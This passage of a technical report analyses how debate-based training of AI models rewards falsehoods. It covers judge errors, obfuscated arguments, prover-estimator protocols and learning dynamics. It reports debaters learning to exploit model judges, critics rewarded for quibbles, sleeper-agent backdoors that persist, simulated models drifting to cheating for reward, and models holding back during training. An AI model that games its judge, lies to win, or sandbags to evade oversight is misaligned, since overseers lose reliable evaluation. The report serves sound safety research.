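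The true side wins with probability 1 − *p*, which gives the same factor. So in an assigned-side debate, a judge who is right 99 percent of the time gives the honest debater and the liar equally weak signals. Which of them improves faster depends on how much better each debater's winning texts are than its losing ones, and on how easily the model can learn the difference.

Bay and Yearick explain that dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor to √(*p*(1 − *p*)) in very large groups. When groups are small, silent groups reduce the factor further. The table gives the signal's average strength as a percentage of its strength at a 50 percent win rate, assuming that the winning and losing texts differ by the same amount in every row.

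| How often lies win | Groups of eight with both wins and losses | Signal without dividing | Signal with dividing, groups of eight | Signal with dividing, very large groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 83% | 64% | 73% | 80% |
| 10% | 57% | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 4% | 6% | 20% |

Dividing makes rare wins count for more, but only slightly more in groups of eight. At a 1 percent win rate, it raises the signal from 4 percent to 6 percent of its strength at an even split. In very large groups, it raises the signal to 20 percent, because almost every group contains a win.

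*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the most weight to prompts where the outcome is almost decided, and much less to evenly split ones. That is true for a single winning text. A lie that is the only winner in a group of eight gets +2.65, while each winner in an even split gets +1. But Bay and Yearick show that the update from the whole group is still larger for the even split, in a ratio of 0.5 to 0.33, if the texts differ equally in both cases.

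How much all these updates add up to depends on how the win rate changes over a run.

### Partial credit for lies that lose

Under the vote-splitting reward of Kenton and colleagues, a debater's reward is its share of the votes. Suppose one lie gets two votes out of eight and another gets none. Both lose, but their rewards are 0.25 and 0. If the algorithm compares only these two, the average is 0.125 and the advantages are +0.125 and −0.125, so training makes the first lie more likely. If only a majority counted, both rewards would be 0 and the pair would produce no update.

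Dividing by the standard deviation makes this much stronger. Suppose that one of eight lies loses by six votes to two and the other seven get no votes. The advantages are about +0.219 and −0.031, and the standard deviation is about 0.083. After the division, the advantages become +2.65 and −0.38, exactly what they would be if the best lie had won by eight votes to none, because the division removes the scale of the rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two texts, the divided advantages show only which text got the higher reward.

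Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, so this calculation may not describe their runs. But it would apply to standard GRPO with any graded reward, such as the judge's confidence.

Partial credit can also make lies that usually lose produce updates far more often. Suppose each vote has a 1 percent chance of going to the lie. With one vote per text, 7.7 percent of groups of eight contain a successful lie. With eight votes per text, the group gets 64 votes, and the chance that at least one goes to a lie is about 47 percent. Without the division, the average update is the same in both cases, because a lie's expected reward is 0.01 either way. The extra votes replace a few large updates with many small ones. If a lie had to win at least five of its eight votes to earn anything, it would succeed less than once in a hundred million debates and produce almost no signal.

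That comparison assumes all the lies are equally unconvincing. If instead 1 percent of them fool the judge on every vote and the rest never do, all three scoring methods give the same result, and a majority rule offers no protection. Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. A majority rule also hides small improvements in honest texts. A correct solution that gets three votes and a wrong one that gets none would both earn 0.

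The quibbles about wording that Kenton and colleagues observed probably result from partial credit. A critic who concedes that a solution is correct earns nothing if all eight votes go to the proposer. A critic whose quibble wins one vote earns 0.125, so quibbling is rewarded more than conceding even though the critic still loses the debate.

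## How often falsehoods win near an honest equilibrium

The hope that rewarded falsehoods become rare late in training rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A lie is harder to defend than to refute.
2. So a debater who faces a capable opponent wins most often by telling the truth, which makes the equilibrium honest.
3. Training moves the debaters towards that equilibrium.
4. So the trained model tells few lies, and few lies are left to win.

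Irving and colleagues claimed only the first step and hoped that the next two would follow.

### Lies that lose and lies that nobody tells

Few falsehoods win if the model has stopped picking false answers, or if it still picks them but nearly always loses with them. In a free-choice debate, stopping matters much more. If truth beats falsehood 99 percent of the time but the model still picks a false answer 30 percent of the time, then by the earlier formula falsehoods win 9.4 percent of debates, almost all of them debates in which both answers are false. If a weaker judge lets truth beat falsehood only 80 percent of the time, but the model picks a false answer just 1 percent of the time, falsehoods win 0.4 percent of debates.

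In an assigned-side debate, one side must always argue for a falsehood, so there is no honest equilibrium. The best that training can achieve is for that side to lose.

Training in a proposer-critic debate can produce a perfectly honest proposer, Alice, and a critic, Bob, who keeps making false criticisms. Once Alice's answers are all correct, Bob has no honest way to win. Even if the judge never believes his false criticisms, he does no worse by making them than by conceding, so he has no incentive to stop.

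### The error bound

Buhl and colleagues argue that if training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, the system answers wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases. "Approximate" means that neither debater could raise its expected reward by more than a small amount by changing its policy. "Global" means that this holds for every alternative policy, including ones very different from the current one.

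A policy here determines how a debater plays on every question, so its expected reward is an average over questions. If a debater lies on one question in a thousand and each lie lowers its reward by a full point, its average reward falls by only a thousandth of a point. Its policy can still count as an approximate equilibrium, which is why the bound allows some errors.

It also depends on several assumptions:

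- The rules of the debate stop debaters from winning with arguments whose flaws nobody can find.
- The people who judge, or the model that imitates them, reward correct answers reliably enough.
- Small errors in the judged claims don't overturn the final answer.
- The model doesn't hold back during training. A model that avoided trying certain winning arguments, such as a good rebuttal it would rather not be trained to use, could settle somewhere other than the equilibrium.

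Buhl and colleagues admit they don't know how to guarantee the last of these, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound covers only whether answers are correct. It doesn't cover false reasoning behind a true answer, or Bob's false criticisms unless they change Alice's answer.

True statements can also have effects that the bound doesn't cover. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a mathematical model of debate in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and may slant each one slightly. Small slants don't change who wins, but they can convey information about a matter the judge wasn't asked to assess, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

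If falsehoods win only 1 percent of debates, a training run of a million debates still rewards falsehood 10,000 times. How far each win moves the weights depends on the training algorithm, as the previous section explained, but the combined effect also depends on how similar the wins are. If all 10,000 came from the same trick, they would push the model in the same direction, whereas unrelated mistakes would push it in many different directions. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a bound on it can't be used to distinguish them.

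### Flaws that neither debater can find

Obfuscated arguments are a known exception to the claim that lies are easy to refute, because neither debater has the computing power to find the flaws in them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time.

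So Bob has to guess. Suppose Alice considers only factors up to the square root, so that exactly one range contains a factor, and she splits the disputed range in half each time. After ten splits, Bob has about one chance in a thousand of still being in the range that contains the factor. In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob could always point to the half with the wrong count only because the example assumed he could work out the correct count.

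Obfuscation also arises outside problems about large numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it appeared, without anyone planning it, in the earlier experiments in which people debated. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because many correct arguments look the same.

One way around the problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, so that any flaw is somewhere in the text. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that a judge can then check a very long argument by examining only a small, fixed number of points. This works only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full. Their definition of a successful protocol also requires only that the false side win less than half the time. A protocol in which the false side won 40 percent of debates could qualify,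 because a judge could repeat the debate many times and take the majority result. Repetition would make the final verdict reliable, but if training rewarded each debate separately, it would still reward false arguments whenever they won.

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol in the 2025 paper, changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims.
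2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human judge can check directly.

Alice wins points from Bob by correctly predicting the direction of his errors. In the large-number example, Bob runs the quick test and gives Alice's claim a probability near zero. If she splits the possible factors into ten ranges, he says that one of them contains a factor and gives each a 10 percent chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't tell which of his estimates are too high or too low. On average she gains nothing, and her false claim loses.

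The protocol's main drawback is that it prevents some false answers from winning by making some true answers lose. Alice can win honestly only if her argument is *stable*, which means small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ percent chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice's conclusion is that a majority do. Then ρ is 4. For a proof with a hundred steps, each of which has to be right, ρ is 100. If the only arguments for a true claim are this fragile, the protocol rejects the claim.

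Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. In the proof, each additional subclaim at a step multiplies the bound on his computation by roughly eight, so Alice can use only a few per step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the kind of error bound that Buhl and colleagues need. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained a mistake, which three of the researchers found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.) The conditions are very strict. Suppose a developer wants 99 percent of answers to be correct, with ρ = 4 and subclaims nested three levels deep. The theorem requires both debaters to be within about eight millionths of a point of their best achievable reward, when the final round alone is worth up to one point. The model must also know the answers, and have a stable argument for them, on all but about eight questions in a million. No developer could realistically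 confirm that a training run had met these conditions, though a model might do well without meeting them.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or pick one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities chosen to give him a good chance of picking a false one. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds on every question, not just on average.

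However, a single debate is only guaranteed to catch a lie with probability 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so a false answer could win up to 63 of every 64 debates. A true answer always wins if Alice argues it properly, so honesty still has a higher expected reward, but only slightly. To catch the lie with 99 percent probability, the judge would need about 290 debates on the same question. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgment as a black box. A developer using this protocol would have to reward Alice for surviving the whole set of debates, because rewarding each debate separately could reward falsehoods very often, even though the equilibrium is honest.

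Researchers disagree about how much these protocols have solved. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary for a wider audience, leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Beth Barnes, who ran the earlier experiments with people, commented that the mathematics was impressive but shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. She was mainly concerned about true arguments that a judge still can't accept. The protocols do help with the narrower problem of how often falsehoods win, at least in theory.

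### Judges who keep making the same mistake

Honesty is the best strategy only if the judge usually recognises the better case. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to cancel out over training, so they worry only about systematic errors. The formulas for free-choice debate show why they make this distinction.

Suppose a judge gets 40 percent of verdicts wrong at random. A true answer still beats a false one 60 percent of the time on every question, so training makes false answers rarer on all of them. It favours true answers only a fifth as strongly as it would with a perfect judge, but if it continues for long enough, the model stops giving false answers and the judge has none left to reward by mistake.

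Now suppose another judge is perfect on 99 percent of questions, but on the remaining 1 percent picks some false answer over the truth 60 percent of the time. On those questions, training makes the false answer more common until both debaters always give it. The judge then picks a falsehood every time, rather than 60 percent of the time, because neither debater offers the truth.

Near the equilibrium, the first judge rewards a falsehood in almost no debates and the second does so in 1 percent, even though the first makes far more mistakes. The equilibrium with the second judge isn't honest, so getting closer to it makes falsehoods win more often.

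The handwritten-digit game of Irving and colleagues had errors of this kind. Before each move, the search algorithm tried 10,000 ways of continuing the game, with full access to the judge, so both sides played close to their best. The liar still won on 11.1 percent of images when the debaters revealed six pixels and on 14.8 percent when they revealed four. Debate helped a great deal, since without it the judge misread 40.6 percent of images when shown six random pixels and 51.8 percent when shown four. But better play by the honest side probably couldn't have removed the remaining errors.

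When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the successful lies in debate clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained some ink. The natural way to show that a 5 isn't an 8 is to point to the blank space where the 8 would have another stroke, which the rules didn't allow.

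Irving and colleagues assigned the sides in this game, but a debater free to choose would learn to name the wrong digit on the images where the liar won. The liar won on about one image in nine when the judge saw six pixels and one in seven when it saw four. The judge was tiny and could see almost nothing, so these figures don't predict how often a language model or a person would be fooled. They do show that falsehoods can keep winning when both sides play very well.

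People have systematic biases too. When a reader asked about this in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving replied that bias can make the scheme fail even before training is considered. Debate is meant to reach the same result as judging every possible line of argument, with less work, but if people are biased, that full process may also give the wrong answer. His example was that people love to be optimistic about new AI safety schemes, which is a problem because many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research.

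Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. But someone would first have to know which kinds those are, and a trained model might find biases that people don't know about. Kenton and colleagues found that proposers and critics both learned to exploit a model judge in some runs. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may vary less from one problem to the next than the mathematics does. If so, exploiting the judge would be easier to learn than doing the mathematics, because the same trick would work on many problems.

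### Reaching the equilibrium and staying there

Even if the judge is good enough and the equilibrium is honest, training still has to get close to that equilibrium, and the debaters have to behave well when they are only close to it.

Irving and colleagues doubted both. They called their hope that nearly optimal debaters would be honest "far from a solid argument". They also noted that a player who is behind in Go has good reason to take risks, such as starting a large fight, because a big loss is no worse than a small one. A debater with a weak case is in the same position. If Alice realises halfway through that "it falls" is wrong, admitting it might give her a 2 percent chance of winning, while a misleading argument might give her 10 percent. Irving and colleagues suggested that a judge could give graded scores, so that a gamble that made her case worse on average would also lower her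 average score. But graded scores also reward lies that lose by less, as the previous section showed.

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou tested whether training reaches the honest equilibrium of prover-estimator debate. They trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion weights, to debate questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator had separate weights, and larger commercial models checked the final claims. Neither debater learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, the provers' average rewards stayed near or below zero, and the smallest prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support.

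Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't reliably turn into something that training can learn, and that small models aren't the only reason. That goes further than their evidence. A prover that hardly changes hasn't been drawn towards lying or honesty, and models that can't break a claim into sensible parts can't really play this game. Their result does show that a proof about an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a training run will reach it, but it gives little evidence about what stronger models would do.

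Even debaters that reach an honest equilibrium might not stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and along the way they learn to point out flaws.
2. Since nobody lies any more, they forget how to refute lies.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

Practice at refuting lies keeps them rare, but debaters lose that practice once lies are rare. In a free-choice debate, lying would return once the debaters were so out of practice that truth won less than half of its debates against some lie. That lie would then spread until the debaters relearned how to refute it, and each of its wins in the meantime would be a rewarded falsehood. A measurement taken while lies were rare would miss all of these wins.

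A developer can make the current model debate older versions of itself, so that it still has to answer lies it no longer tells. Irving and colleagues mention that the first AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against a pool of past opponents, while later versions did well without one. Assigned-side debate also keeps giving the model practice at refuting lies, because one side always has to lie, but it trains the same model to lie well.

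The best available evidence about cycling comes from a test by Kenton and colleagues. They saved copies of their model throughout training and had Alice from one point debate Bob from up to 5 percent of the run earlier or later. If the debaters were cycling, an older Bob might beat a newer Alice who had lost the ability to counter him. Against a fixed Bob, Alice improved until about 40 percent of the way through training. Against a fixed Alice, Bob improved until about 25 percent. After that the win rates were fairly stable, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

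This is encouraging, but it isn't a strong test of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared. Copies so close together in training would reveal a fast cycle but could easily miss a slow one, in which a skill faded over half the run. More importantly, the danger of forgetting would be greatest for a model that was almost always right, and about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong when her accuracy levelled off. Bob therefore had plenty of real mistakes to practise on throughout the run.

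## How many falsehoods are rewarded from the start of training

A model that gives almost no false answers at the end of training may have given many at the start, some of which won debates before training removed them. The low final rate doesn't show how much falsehood the whole run rewarded. That depends on how often the model was wrong at the start, how quickly that rate fell, and how often its false answers won during training.

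### Adding up a whole run

The following calculation for free-choice debate is original to this report. As before, *x* is the chance that a debater picks a false answer, and *a* is the chance that a true answer beats a false one. For now, *a* stays constant, and a model that gives a false answer could always have given the true one.

As shown earlier, a true answer is more likely to win than a false one by *a* − ½. Suppose each debate makes the kind of answer that wins more than average slightly more common, in proportion to how common it already is. The share of false answers then changes like this:

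d*x*/d*t* = −η *x*(1 − *x*)(*a* − ½)

Here *t* is the number of debates, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each debate moves the probabilities. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes the change slow when nearly all the answers are true or nearly all are false, because few debates are then between a true answer and a false one.

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a successful variant spreads through a population. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some standard learning rules turn into this equation when their steps are very small.

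By the earlier formula, a false answer beats a true one in a share 2*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *a*) of debates. Adding up these wins from the starting share, *x*₀, until no false answers are left gives:

total = 2*x*₀(1 − *a*) / (η(*a* − ½))

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) cancels out because debates between truth and falsehood are the only ones in which a falsehood can beat the truth and the only ones that teach the model to prefer the truth. When such debates are rare, false wins and progress both slow down in the same proportion.

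The table shows the results for a model that starts with 40 percent false answers. It also counts debates in which both answers are false.

| Chance that truth beats falsehood | False answers that beat a true one | False answers that beat another false one | Debates until 1 percent of answers are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2/η | 0.28/η | 10.5/η |
| 0.75 | 0.8/η | 0.44/η | 16.8/η |
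| 0.6 | 3.2/η | 1.11/η | 41.9/η |

If η is 0.001, for example, falsehoods beat the truth 200, 800 or 3,200 times. A smaller learning rate gives more false wins, but each one changes the weights less, so their total effect stays the same. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times smaller for debate than for training without a critic, to keep the two roles stable. In this calculation, that would quadruple the number of rewarded falsehoods but not their total effect.

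Half of the wins by false answers over true ones come early in training, before the share of false answers has fallen from 40 to 20 percent. That fall takes less than a quarter of the time needed to reach 1 percent.

When one false answer beats another, training makes the more convincing one more common. It does not make falsehood more common overall, because it also penalises the losing answer. With the strongest judge in the table, these debates produce more than half of all rewarded falsehoods.

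The starting model matters, since halving *x*₀ halves the number of times that falsehood beats the truth. The judge matters more. Raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts that number by a factor of sixteen, and to get the same reduction from a better starting model, a developer would need one that began with 2.5 percent false answers instead of 40. (Strictly, *a* also depends on how well the debaters argue, so training the honest side to explain itself better can have the same effect as a better judge.)

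The total number of rewarded falsehoods grows without limit as *a* falls towards ½. At exactly ½, training doesn't favor true or false answers, so false answers keep winning 40 percent of debates throughout training. Below ½, false answers become more common until the model gives only false answers.

Using truth's average win rate can underestimate the number of false wins during training. Suppose truth wins 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 60 percent on the rest, and the model learns each question separately. The average win rate of 75 percent would suggest 0.8/η false wins per question, but the actual figure is 1.7/η, the average of 0.2/η and 3.2/η. If truth wins less than half the time on even a few questions, the total number of false wins never stops growing.

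### When false answers become rare

That learning rule may be too optimistic about the end of a run. In practice, training changes the probabilities only indirectly, through the model's weights. The simplest version has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of a false answer, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Training moves it in whichever direction raises the expected reward, by an amount proportional to how much the reward would change. The share of false answers then follows a different equation:

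d*x*/d*t* = −η *x*²(1 − *x*)²(*a* − ½)

The log-odds fall at a constant speed under the first rule, but more and more slowly under this one. When the model hardly ever gives a false answer, making false answers even rarer barely changes its average reward, so the training signal is tiny.

False wins over the truth now add up to:

total = 2(1 − *a*)/(η(*a* − ½)) × ln(starting odds ÷ current odds)

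The odds are *x*/(1 − *x*). Because they keep shrinking towards zero, the total never levels off. With *a* = 0.75 and 40 percent false answers at the start, the figures are:

| Share of false answers | Debates so far | False wins over the truth so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 430/η | 8.4/η |
| 0.1% | 4,000/η | 13.0/η |
| 0.01% | 40,000/η | 17.6/η |

Each tenfold drop in false answers takes about ten times as long as the one before and adds another 4.6/η false wins. The same η gives steps of different sizes under the two rules, so these totals are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But a long run eventually stops adding false wins under the first rule, while under the second it keeps adding them ever more slowly.

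Hennes, Morrill and colleagues demonstrated the same slowdown with a coin-matching game in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). The learner won a round by choosing the same side of the coin as its opponent, who chose heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switched, the plain-gradient learner had become so unlikely to choose tails that it was slow to adapt. A learner that used multiplicative updates adapted much faster. When the researchers added a third move that always lost, the plain-gradient learner's shortfall grew in proportion to the length of the game.

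Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the natural gradient, a standard correction to the plain gradient, removes the extra slowdown and gives the replicator equation exactly.

Neither rule describes a language model very well, because it doesn't store a separate probability for each question, and what it learns from one debate affects its answers in others. If the model learned from common lies that lying loses debates, rare lies might disappear much faster than the second rule implies. But if that lesson didn't carry over to rare lies, a lie told once in ten thousand debates could last for most of a run.

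### Starting from deliberately wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues tested the most basic implication of both equations, that a bad start shouldn't prevent recovery as long as truth has the advantage. They gave the proposer the prompt described earlier, which told it to solve each problem privately and then plant an error, such as a flipped sign or an off-by-one count. The reward was still the judge's verdict, and the judge had its usual instructions.

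The format was proposer-critic debate, so *a* doesn't apply directly. In the first equation, *a* − ½ becomes the rate at which the judge accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the judge accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, the difference is 0.7, so training should teach the proposer to disobey its prompt.

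The proposer initially followed its instructions to mislead. Its accuracy started much lower than usual, and its early solutions contained unexplained leaps or answers that its own working didn't support. Later in training, it ignored the instructions and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary runs. This happened with both the standard judge and the weakened one. With the weakened judge, it happened even when the critic was also instructed to mislead, although the judge's verdicts were then less reliable.

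Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. They estimate that learning to disregard the prompt took about 20 percent of the training steps, but that figure is for a proposer trained with the weakened judge and no critic. That proposer went on to exploit the judge. Recovery in debate may well have taken longer, because the learning rate was smaller and only half of each batch trained the proposer.

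The result supports the calculation only in a general way, because we would expect recovery here under almost any sensible learning rule. It also doesn't show that debate caused the recovery, since accuracy rose without a critic too. Accuracy rose because the judge could usually tell right solutions from wrong ones.

A normal peak can also hide an unusually large number of rewarded falsehoods. Under the first learning rule, with a judge whose error rates stay fixed, the number of wrong solutions that the judge accepts over the run is proportional to −ln(1 − *x*₀). A proposer that starts with 95 percent wrong answers would therefore earn about six times as many rewards for wrong answers as one that starts with 40 percent, even if the two are equally accurate by the end. (These starting shares are only an illustration.)

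The calculation assumes that a true answer is always available. In Kenton and colleagues' ordinary debate runs, about a quarter of the final answers were still wrong, presumably because the proposer couldn't solve those problems. When no true answer is available, the proposer keeps giving wrong ones, and every further step of training rewards some of them.

Training also overrides a prompt much more easily than a trained habit. The model could already solve many of the problems and was prompted to do so privately, so training mainly had to teach it to ignore one instruction. Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a "relatively mild stress test" and leave trained misbehaviour to future work. Barzdukas and colleagues point to earlier research on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The misbehaviour persisted after later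 reinforcement learning on prompts without the phrase.

### When truth's advantage changes

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that *a* stays constant. Both debaters learn, and in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, both were still improving a quarter of the way through training. *a* rises if the honest side learns to explain its case faster than the dishonest side learns to mislead, and falls if the dishonest side learns faster.

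Even a short period in which false answers have the advantage can greatly increase the number of falsehoods that training rewards. Suppose the debaters are bad at refuting lies at first, so a true answer wins only 40 percent of debates against a false one. After 20/η debates they improve, and true answers win 75 percent from then on. A model that starts with 40 percent false answers has 83 percent by that point. Under the first learning rule, the whole run rewards about 19/η falsehoods, including those in debates where both answers are false. If true answers had won 75 percent from the start, the total would have been about 1.2/η, or roughly one fifteenth as many, although the model ends up honest in both cases.

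This gives developers a reason to check how well the judge and the debaters perform before training starts, rather than rely on the debaters to improve during it. For instance, teaching the model to refute common lies first might keep those lies from spreading.

The mathematics behind the first equation is more secure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the change in any trait of a model's texts during a training step. The change equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplied each text's probability. If the trait is "this answer is false" and the factors depend on win rates as assumed above, the result is the replicator equation.

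Soubki and colleagues checked this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt suggested an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. Their estimates closely followed the measured change in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model. However, they calculated the factors from the model before and after each update, so the test shows that the accounting works but doesn't show that anyone could predict the factors from a judge's win rates.

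Their results also show a problem with treating true and false answers as two separate groups. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. Training had rewarded only correct answers, but it had also strengthened the habit of following suggestions, because doing so often produced correct answers. A debater could similarly pick up a habit that usually wins with true answers, and then give false ones when the habit misleads it.

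### Whether the starting point washes out

With enough training, the effects of the initial weights and prompts may disappear, because they only determine where training begins, while the rules of the debate and the judge's instructions affect every update. If so, developers should concentrate on the rules.

Barzdukas and colleagues provide some support for this. They prove that when plain gradient training chooses among a fixed set of behaviours, every behaviour with less than the highest reward eventually disappears, wherever training starts. They also tested this on a language model with one billion weights. They first trained it on a mixture of three habits, each of which was to answer questions labelled up to a cutoff year and refuse later ones. The cutoffs were 2024, 2025 and 2026, and only 5 percent of the examples showed the 2026 habit. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled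 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026, the model followed the 2026 habit 96 percent of the time.

But training can undo good starting points too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* includes a simulation in which cheating always earns a reward of 1, while honest work averages 0.8 because some tasks are too hard. When cheating was rare at the start, the simulated model first learned to work honestly, but switched to cheating with more training. In another simulation, *Physics of RL*, reasoning aimed at getting reward could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start, provided the training was diverse enough.

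The same thing would happen on a debate question where the judge prefers a falsehood. Suppose truth wins 40 percent of the time. Under the first learning rule, a model that starts with 40 percent false answers reaches 50 percent after about 4/η debates, and a model that starts with 1 percent takes about 46/η. Under the second rule, they take about 16/η and 1,080/η. Starting with few false answers only delays the problem, but the delay could last for an entire training run if the second rule is closer to how the model learns.

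Even if the starting point doesn't affect the final model's accuracy, it affects how many falsehoods win during training. Those wins could change the model in ways that its final accuracy doesn't reveal, especially if debate rewards never test for those changes, though a developer who cares only about the final answers might not mind.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the plain gradient, if two behaviours tie for the highest reward, whichever is more common at the start increases its lead. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them stays fixed. Training doesn't correct the imbalance in either case, so if a misleading explanation of a true answer wins as often as an honest one, a model that starts out preferring misleading explanations may keep doing so. Geodesic found that simulated runs starting with two equally good behaviours in equal shares ended up favouring different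 ones, depending on which the model happened to try early on. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this effect.

Training also can't correct behaviour in situations it never covers. In the experiment with dated questions, the model kept refusing every question labelled 2027, because all three habits included that refusal and no training question tested it. Debate training likewise couldn't correct a habit of lying only when there is no opponent, because that habit would never make the model lose a debate.

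Studies of other kinds of training show a similar split. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in five environments one after another and found that the order made little difference to their final performance there. But for agents trained in two environments, the order strongly affected performance in unseen environments. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained pairs of neural networks on two tasks in opposite orders, then gave them identical final training. The paired networks ended up behaving much alike, but their internal representations still differed.

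Earlier training sometimes affects ordinary performance as well. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) tested a method that trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, with a setting that controls how closely the model stays to the original. Models trained first at a higher value and then at a lower one did worse at logic than models trained only at the lower value, despite training for twice as many steps. The comparison covered only five pairs of runs and didn't involve learning from fresh attempts, so it is weak evidence about debate.

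Accuracy at the start may also be a poor predictor of how training will go. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compared two ways of preparing language models for reinforcement learning. Both produced models with similar scores, but one produced models with much less varied outputs, and those models improved less and were more likely to collapse during training. Two debaters with the same share of false answers could also differ in variety, and the less varied one might take much longer to find a true answer that wins.

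An unreliable judge early in training might slow later learning too. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), small language models played simple button games in which rewards either depended on their answers or didn't. Models whose rewards depended on their answers learned faster afterwards, while the others learned about as fast as models with no earlier reward training. The paper predicts that the benefit shrinks as more of the rewards become unrelated to the answers, but the experiment compared only the two extremes. If the prediction holds for debate and the judge begins by guessing, the model would learn more slowly from better verdicts later, and false answers could keep winning for longer.

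## False answers that convince a weak judge

The calculations so far mostly held the judge's error rates constant. In real training those rates can rise, because each wrong answer that wins makes the model more likely to write others like it. How much they rise depends heavily on whether an opponent argues back.

### Training without an opponent

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school math problems without giving it the right answers. The model wrote four answers to each problem, judged them itself, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 percent of the answers to 1,319 new problems, up from 72 percent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

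Correct answers can account for at most 20 of those 94 percentage points, so at least 74 percent of answers were false but rewarded. The same subtraction gives at least 51 percent before training.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it started out 76 to 88 percent correct, and the judge's pass rate ended only 9 to 13 points above accuracy. A judge can't accept more wrong answers than the model gives, so the danger is greatest on problems near the limit of the model's ability. Even there, the effect may not appear. When Zhou repeated the experiment with one of Google's Gemma models, the judge's pass rate diverged from accuracy in three of five runs.

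Stronger judges also accepted more wrong answers after training. Zhou had models that played no part in the training judge the same answers. A Qwen model three and a half times as large accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers from before training and 77 percent of those from after. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, went from 44 to 55 percent. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the panel accepted 73 percent of wrong answers by the end of that training. These answers had bad arithmetic but were neatly laid out and shorter than before, so padding alone doesn't explain why the judges accepted them.

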